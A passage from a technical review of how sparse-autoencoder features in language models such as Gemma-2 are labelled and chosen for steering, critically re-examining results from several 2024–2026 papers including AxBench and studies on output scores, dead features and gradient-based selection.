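In the hand comparison of 100 features, half from MLP layers and half from the residual stream, the labels in 41 percent of the pairs were similar. In the other pairs, the labels combined as they did for the war feature, differed in how general they were, or had no clear relation.

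The comparison covers only the small share of labels that passed both the input and the output test. Based on the average pass rates of projection labels on Gemma's features, 28 percent of the residual labels and 8 percent of the MLP labels would pass both if the results were independent. They probably aren't, since a feature with a clear theme should do better on both tests, so the true shares may be higher.

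The filter also favours features whose two labels agree, because a projection label can pass the input test only if text containing the promoted words tends to activate the feature. This removes features that are active just before the words they promote, unless those words also activate them. It might well have removed the reputation feature. So the 41 percent probably overstates how often the two labels agree across all features.

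Deciding whether two labels combine also takes judgment. For one MLP feature in layer 19, the activating text suggested political events and milestones, while projection suggested days, weeks and months. The researchers counted this as a combination, perhaps because political events have dates. But readers looking for a link can find one between many unrelated labels. Giving them some mismatched pairs, with the trigger label of one feature and the effect label of another, would show how often they see a connection that isn't there.

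If two labels for a feature are unrelated, one of them may be bad. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' example, the projection and TokenChange labels disagree even with each other, and the label from activating text, "mentions of notable locations, organizations, or events", is vague. It's therefore worth testing each label separately before trying to explain the difference.

| Trigger label on the input test | Effect label on the output test | What to record |
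|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | Both labels, and a combined label only if steering on activating prompts supports it |
| Fails | Passes | The effect label, with the trigger marked as unknown |
| Passes | Fails | The trigger label, with the effect marked as unknown |
| Fails | Fails | No label |

"Passes" should mean a clear result over several runs.

### Finding triggers for features that never activate

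Some features, called dead features, have no known trigger because they never activate on the sampled text. At first they can be labeled only by their effects, but an effect label can also help find a trigger. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried this on 1,850 Gemma-2 2B features that Neuronpedia had classed as dead, spread equally across layers and between MLP and residual SAEs.

For each feature, they had a language model write 150 sentences that should activate it according to its output-based labels. They also built 1,450 token sequences, each starting with the special token that marks the beginning of a text, followed by 1 to 32 of the tokens found by projection and TokenChange. They counted a feature as revived if any prompt activated it. They revived 85 MLP features (9.1 percent) and 491 residual features (62 percent).

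The percentages don't match the sample size of 1,850. If 85 is 9.1 percent of the MLP features, there were about 934 of them, and if 491 is 62 percent of the residual features, there were about 792. That makes about 1,726 in total, which is 124 too few. An equal split would give 925 of each type, so the missing features seem to be residual ones. If the researchers tested 925 residual features and revived 491, the rate would be 53 percent. Either way, the rate is much higher for residual features than for MLP features.

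Of the 576 revived features, 423 (73 percent) responded to a prompt with only the start token and one other token. Another 70 (12 percent) responded to one of the sentences. The rest presumably responded to longer sequences of tokens.

This leaves open whether some features were active on the start token. Paulo and colleagues discard Gemma's activations there because they learned that these SAEs were not trained on that position, and an SAE can give meaningless values on vectors unlike its training data. Gur-Arieh and colleagues do not mention excluding them. Gemma processes text from left to right, so its vector at the start token is the same whatever comes next, and a feature active there is active on every prompt that begins with that token. Such a feature would count as dead only if Neuronpedia had ignored the start token. An easy check is to run the start token alone and see whether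 any of these features are active.

Even if none of the features were active on the start token, a single-word text is unusual input. The residual stream at that word consists largely of the word's own vector and what the layers have added to it. In a model that embeds and unembeds tokens with the same matrix, a feature that promotes a word may well respond to that word's vector if the feature's encoder weights are similar to its decoder direction. This would help explain why residual features revived so much more often than MLP features, whose SAEs take only the MLP layer's update as input. Running the same number of prompts made from random tokens would test whether the feature's own tokens matter.

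The sentences are better evidence of a meaningful trigger, though they account for few of the revivals. For example, projection labelled a layer 23 feature as being about gaming, players and game mechanics. It activated on a line about player agency, with "choices and consequences, branching narratives". When the researchers steered with the feature, the model wrote about game tutorials, game balance and a new version of a game.

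The label "gaming" describes the effect well, but it can't be the full trigger. Text about games is common, and if all of it activated the feature, Neuronpedia probably wouldn't have classed the feature as dead. The line that worked reads like notes on game design, so the trigger may be much narrower. Varying that line a little at a time could show which part activates the feature.

Using a larger or better-matched corpus may be a simpler way to get many inactive features to activate. Paulo and colleagues found that 15 percent of features never activated when they cut their sample into pieces of 256 tokens. The share was 5 percent with pieces of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, and 1 percent with 256-token pieces of text closer to the training data.

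### Labels from experts with steering tools

If automated labels miss output features, people who can steer the model should do better. In 2026, Parkhamchuk and Payne reported a test of this from SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. They first checked 50 labels that EleutherAI's Delphi software had written from activating text, for features in layer 20 of Gemma-2 2B, and judged 19 of them faulty. In 7 cases, the feature was better explained by what it predicted, but the label described only its inputs. They estimate that about 15 percent of features are of this kind. Given 7 cases out of 50, the plausible range is about 7 to 26 percent, and it applies only to this layer.

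They then compared labels for 27 features from Delphi, from an AI agent with tools for testing hypotheses and steering, and from interpretability researchers who used Neuronpedia to try prompts and steer the model. Their summary reports scores of 58 percent for the researchers, 82 percent for the agent and 84 percent for Delphi, but the 58 percent is the researchers' detection score, while the other two figures are averages over three tests.

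| Source of label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 |
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 |

Averaged over the three tests, the experts' labels scored 14 points below the agent's and 16 below Delphi's. On detection alone, the gaps were 23 and 27 points. The experts' labels were on the right subject, since their embedding scores, which measure how similar a label is to activating passages, were almost the same as those of the automated labels. They scored lower when a language model had to use them as rules for sorting passages or tokens.

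All three are input tests, so the experiment doesn't show whether the experts' labels predicted the effects of steering better. Any attention the experts paid to effects could only lower their scores. The expert wrote that feature 11 anticipates a next token related to applications, and this label scored 55 percent on detection. Delphi's label described the input patterns and scored 85.5 percent. As with the reputation feature, the judge can't easily tell from a whole passage where the model expects a certain word.

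Detail also put labels at a disadvantage. For a feature active on phrases such as "so far", the expert's label covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date" and named the word in each that activated the feature. It scored 59 percent, while Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 percent. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the experts' labels better because the experts wrote them to meet the researchers' quality criteria, which include edge cases and effects on the output. These are reasonable criteria for a label, but the experiment has no independent measure of which labels were right.

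The agent rarely used its steering tool, which searched for a suitable strength using KL divergence, because steering results did not improve its detection and fuzzing scores. It spent 45 attempts rewording one label to gain about two points. As the researchers improved its instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's. An agent that gets feedback only from input tests has no reason to find out what a feature does to the output.

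Parkhamchuk and Payne take the results as weak evidence that the quality of the SAE's features limits the scores more than the labelling method does. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* (ICLR 2026) suggests instead that some features seem impossible to explain because earlier studies asked for an explanation in one attempt, and it uses agents that refine their explanations through experiments. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent also refined its labels and did no better than Delphi's single attempt, but 27 features from one layer are too few to settle whether refinement helps. Scoring the three sets of labels on the three-way choice test, with texts generated after all the labels were final, would show whether the experts' knowledge of steering made their labels better at predicting its effects.

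## What a high score says about usefulness for steering

Someone who wants a model to write about a topic can search a catalogue of features for a matching label and turn that feature up. An output test measures only whether the label describes the resulting change in the text. A feature with an accurate label may still be useless for steering, because turning it up may stop the model from answering the question or writing readable sentences.

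In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to rate interpretability methods by how useful they are for control. They intervened on the units that SAEs, vocabulary projection and other methods provide, and measured how often an intervention had its intended effect and how much it reduced the text's coherence. The interventions often made the text less coherent, and prompting worked better.

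### AxBench's steering score

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, has become the usual way to make such comparisons. Each concept comes with a feature whose label names it. The tester steers the feature while the model replies to ordinary instructions, and a judge model rates each reply 0, 1 or 2 on three questions:

- Concept ($C$): does the reply contain the concept in the label?
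- Instruction ($I$): is the reply on the topic of the instruction?
- Fluency ($F$): is the reply well-formed?

The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

or zero if any of them is zero. The invented cases below show how this differs from an ordinary average.

| Reply | $C$ | $I$ | $F$ | Average | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
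| Repeats a word from the label | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Answers well without the concept | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Answers well and works the concept in awkwardly | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Answers well and works the concept in naturally | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first reply scores zero here, although it would do well on every output test that judges generated text. The instruction rating is still lenient because the judge considers only the topic, so a wrong answer on the right topic can get a 2.

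Output tests are meant to steer all features equally strongly, whereas AxBench tests several strengths for each feature on five instructions, then scores the best one on five others. Tuning the strength suits a benchmark of usefulness, since a user would also tune it.

A feature can score low because it steers badly or because its label is wrong. For example, the feature that promotes war could get a zero under the label "business and competition", even if it is very good at making the model write about war. The steering score therefore depends on the label as much as the score from an output test does.

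### Filtering features by output score

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad and her co-authors tested whether their output score identifies features that steer well. The score is high when steering makes a feature's projected tokens likely. While steering with a feature, they had the two Gemma-2 models continue 50 neutral openings by 20 tokens and counted how many of the feature's projected tokens appeared. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per continuation without a filter, and 1.1 to 1.4 when they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9. Dropping the same number of features at random did not significantly improve the average. The filter also helped among late-layer features alone, so its benefit does not come only from selecting late layers.

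The first experiment is partly circular, because the output score and the count use the same list of 20 tokens. The AxBench experiment is a better test because its judge looks for a concept described in words. It covers 1,000 pairs of a concept and a feature from layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2 9B Instruct. The table also includes AxBench's published results for three other methods: ReFT-r1, which learns a steering direction from examples of the concept; LoRA, which fine-tunes the model on such examples; and prompting, where another model writes an instruction to include the concept.

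| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, AxBench's published result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, no filter, run by Arad and her co-authors | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| SAE, at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| SAE, at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

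Arad and her co-authors describe their filter as a two- to threefold improvement. That compares their filtered features with AxBench's published SAE scores, which they beat by factors of 2.9 at layer 20 and 3.4 at layer 31. The improvement over their own unfiltered runs is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. The rest was present before filtering, and they suggest it came from a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge.

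The order of averaging may also have contributed. Suppose one reply gets 2 for concept, 0 for instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. Averaging each rating across the replies first gives 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. Taking each reply's harmonic mean first gives 0 for both, so the average is 0. Arad and her co-authors average the ratings first, which never gives a lower result than the other order. If Wu and colleagues scored each reply first, the two sets of unfiltered results aren't comparable.

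At layer 31, the filtered features score higher than ReFT-r1. At layer 20, they reach 87 percent of ReFT-r1's score. The paper reports 90.7 percent of the best method's score, which matches the ratio to LoRA's score of 0.602. Prompting scores about twice as high as the best SAE result at both layers.

The filter also changes which concepts the average covers. AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, so a concept whose feature fails the filter has no replacement. Arad and her co-authors don't say how many concepts were left or how they counted the dropped ones, but the scores settle part of this. Let $s$ be the share of concepts that pass the filter, $m_k$ their average score and $m_d$ the average of those dropped. Then

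$$0.293 = s\,m_k + (1-s)\,m_d .$$

If the dropped concepts had counted as zero, the filtered result would be $s\,m_k$, which can't exceed 0.293. The reported result is 0.546, so the average must cover only the concepts that passed, assuming both figures come from the same replies. Since $m_d$ can't be negative, at most $0.293/0.546 = 54$ percent of the concepts passed at layer 20. At layer 31, the limit is 82 percent.

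The filter shows which concepts the SAE can steer towards, but it doesn't improve steering for the others. The scores for ReFT-r1, LoRA and prompting cover all the concepts, including those the filter removed. Concepts that a single likely token can express may also be easier for every method. For a fair comparison, one would score the other methods on only the remaining concepts, or give each concept several candidate features and use the output score to choose among them.

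### Interpretability and steering across 90 SAEs

Many people choose features by how well their labels score on input tests. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined whether this works for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on one middle layer each of Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 3B and Gemma-2 9B, using five SAE designs and six sparsity levels, from about 50 to 820 active features per token. For each SAE, they separately averaged the input scores and AxBench steering scores of 100 features with labels written from activating text.

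Across SAEs, Kendall's tau between the average input score and the average steering score was 0.298, with a 95 percent interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Tau is the share of SAE pairs that the two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A tau of 0.298 means that the two rankings agreed on about 65 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Part of this weak relation probably comes from sparsity. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs with similar numbers of active features, the average tau fell to 0.165, and its interval included zero. Tau was 0.54 for the sparsest SAEs and slightly, but not significantly, negative for those with about 520 or 820 active features.

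These figures compare whole SAEs. To compare individual features, Wang and colleagues kept only the 10 percent of features with the highest input scores in each SAE. This lowered the steering score by 35 percent for Gemma-2 2B and 19 percent for Gemma-2 9B, and raised it by 10 percent for Qwen, compared with using all the features.

Their examples show how much of the mismatch can come from the labels. One Gemma-2 2B feature has the label "words related to actions or processes in various contexts", an input score of 0.57 and a steering score of 1.32. When this feature was steered, the model continued "I heard that" with a sentence about a shop planning to open a branch. Nearly any sentence mentions an action or a process, so we can learn little about the feature from its high steering score.

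The input score of 0.57 is also poor. The judge sees 14 passages, 4 from the feature's activating text and 10 chosen at random. If the random passages don't activate the feature, a judge that always answers "none of them" is right 71 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues call features like this one moderately interpretable, but a judge might do better without the label.

In the opposite case, a Qwen feature labelled "terms related to differentiation in mathematical contexts" had a perfect input score of 1 but a steering score of 0. When the feature was steered, the model repeated that it was "Math and Science". The feature seems to push the text towards mathematics, but its label is narrower. A label written from the feature's effects might have scored higher, although the repetition would still have lowered the fluency rating.

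Wang and colleagues found reason to distrust input scores when choosing features for steering. But they didn't score any labels with an output test, so their results don't show whether the intervention score or the three-way choice test would do better.

### Choosing features by the change in confidence

Wang and colleagues also propose a way to select features that ignores labels. They run the model on the opening "From my experience," with and without amplifying a feature, and record the probability of the most likely next token, $p_{\max}$, each time. The change in token confidence is

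$$\Delta C = -\ln p_{\max}^{\text{steered}} + \ln p_{\max}^{\text{clean}} .$$

If amplification raises the top probability from 0.2 to 0.8, $\Delta C$ is −1.39. If it lowers the top probability from 0.2 to 0.05, $\Delta C$ is +1.39. Features with large positive or negative values are the candidates for steering, and features with values near zero hardly affect the prediction. The formula can also use the top 3, 5 or 10 tokens, but using only the top token gave the highest steering scores.

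Anyone reusing the method should check how the code amplifies the feature, because the main text says that all other features stay unchanged, while the appendix says that they stay at zero. Setting them to zero would remove most of what the SAE had encoded, and the change in confidence would include the effect of that loss.

| Features used | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-2.5 3B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
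| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Choosing features by output score multiplied the steering score by 1.7 to 1.8 on three models, which supports the usefulness of the filter that Arad and her co-authors proposed. Choosing by confidence raised it further. Wang and colleagues report a 52.52 percent advantage over the output score, but that figure is the gap in percentage points between two average gains over using all features, 127.6 percent for confidence and 75.1 percent for output score. Measured against the output-score results, the gains from choosing by confidence are 41, 37 and 13 percent on the three models. The output score did better in 3 of the 15 combinations of model and SAE design.

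The way they formed the selection may also inflate the gain. They ranked each SAE's features by $\Delta C$, tried several subsets at each end of the ranking, some with only one to five features, measured the steering score of each subset and kept the best. As with FADE's faithfulness, taking the best of several results raises the score, here even if the ranking is meaningless. Suppose one feature in ten has a steering score of 1 and the rest score 0, so that the average is 0.1. Now rank the features at random and take the best of the top one, two, three, four or five features at either end. If the first good feature at either end is in position $j$, some subset has an average of at least $1/j$, so the expected result is at least

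$$\sum_{j=1}^{5} \frac{0.81^{\,j-1}\times 0.19}{j} \approx 0.35 .$$

That is three and a half times the true average, even though the ranking is random. Real scores are less extreme, and Wang and colleagues used subsets of the same size for the output-score selection, but they don't say that they also picked the best of several subsets for it. Running a random ranking through the same procedure would show how much of the gain comes from picking the best subset.

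After selection, tau between input scores and steering scores fell to 0.08, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.22. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability doesn't predict steering among the features that steer best. That may be true, but an SAE's steering score after selection can rest on as few as one feature, while its input score is still an average over 100, and the added noise would weaken any correlation. The intervals before and after selection also overlap, so the fall is uncertain.

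The gain, whatever its exact size, doesn't show that any label is accurate. Confidence selection measures how much a feature affects the next token, without using the label or recording which token became more likely. A feature with a large effect and a false label would pass the selection and then fail the concept rating, while a feature with a true label but a gradual effect on style might not pass. Confidence selection is best used before a label test, to remove features that have little effect, and not as a substitute for one.

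### Choosing features by their activations

Instead of searching labels, researchers commonly run the model on many prompts, find the features whose activations have the strongest statistical relation to some behaviour, and steer those features. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* why this can fail even with perfect measurements.

Suppose a model's internal state has two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, and $b$ is 0 on every prompt. The outputs $F = a$ and $F = a + 5b$ are then identical on those prompts, so no statistic computed from the prompts can distinguish them. Steering by one unit along $b$ changes the first output by 0 and the second by 5. In the experiments, nearly all of the typical steering edit lay in directions along which the activations didn't vary across the few prompts in each test group.

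The missing information is in the model, and one can get it by computing the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the internal state changes slightly. For an edit $\Delta$ to the state $H$, the predicted effect is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)\cdot\nabla F(H)\big],$$

which takes one backward pass per prompt. Guo and colleagues compared this with a regression coefficient that predicts the output from a feature's activation. They used eleven tasks, such as completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and four pairs of a model and its SAEs from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families.

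Among features chosen for their large coefficients, the coefficient was typically more than a hundred times larger than the effect of a small steering step. Guo and colleagues also switched off single features. When this caused a change, the gradient predicted its direction correctly in 91 to 97 percent of cases, and the coefficient did so in 17 to 35 percent. The coefficient may have been right less than half the time partly because a regression that uses only the last token predicts no change for a feature that is inactive at that token.

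The highest-ranked feature is not always the best choice for steering. On the Turkish prompt, switching off the feature that the statistical method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the results, so it is only an illustration. But across the experiments, features chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or regression coefficients.

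Gradients predict the effects of small steps, whereas output tests steer hard enough to change what the model writes. Guo and colleagues found that gradients still predicted better than coefficients for steps as large as a feature's highest activation, but many output tests use larger steps. Like the change in confidence, a gradient gives no information about the label.

*SAEScientist-Bench* has evidence from AI agents that search for features. Each agent gets a concept and has to find the best feature for it among 131,000 in one layer of Gemma-2 9B Instruct. It can write texts and see which features they activate, but it gets no steering results. The benchmark then scores how well the chosen feature separates texts with the concept from texts without it, including confusing ones. For the concept of Portuguese, for example, these include English texts about the language. It also steers the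 feature and rates how relevant the replies are to the concept, from 0 to 4. If $T_f$, $T_{\text{base}}$ and $T_{\text{random}}$ are the average ratings with the feature, without steering and with a random direction,

$$\text{Steering} = 100 \times \max\Big(0,\ \frac{T_f - \max(T_{\text{base}}, T_{\text{random}})}{4}\Big).$$

Across ten agents and 20 concepts, the best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 on separating texts, close to the 98.9 scored by features experts chose. On steering, the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts' features scored 57.8. The experts' features made replies about 2.3 rating points more relevant than the stronger control did, and the best agent's features made them about 1.3 points more relevant.

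Some of the gap comes from how the benchmark chose the expert features, because a few are public steering presets that people had already selected for their effects. Activation is still of some use as a guide, since the six agents that separated texts best also had the highest steering scores, though this may only show that stronger agents do better at everything. The agents had no trial results for the candidate features, which would have helped most by showing which ones changed the output.

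A person choosing a feature can do that trial quickly, since computing one output score took Arad and her co-authors about six seconds on a single graphics card. It makes sense to collect several features whose trigger or effect labels mention the concept, drop those with little impact, and run an output test on the rest. The features that pass should then be tested on the user's own instructions, with a plain prompt as the baseline. It is unknown how much the output test adds to filtering by impact. One could find out by running the intervention score, the three-way choice test and AxBench's score on the same features and labels, using new prompts for each, and checking whether the label scores predict steering better than impact alone.
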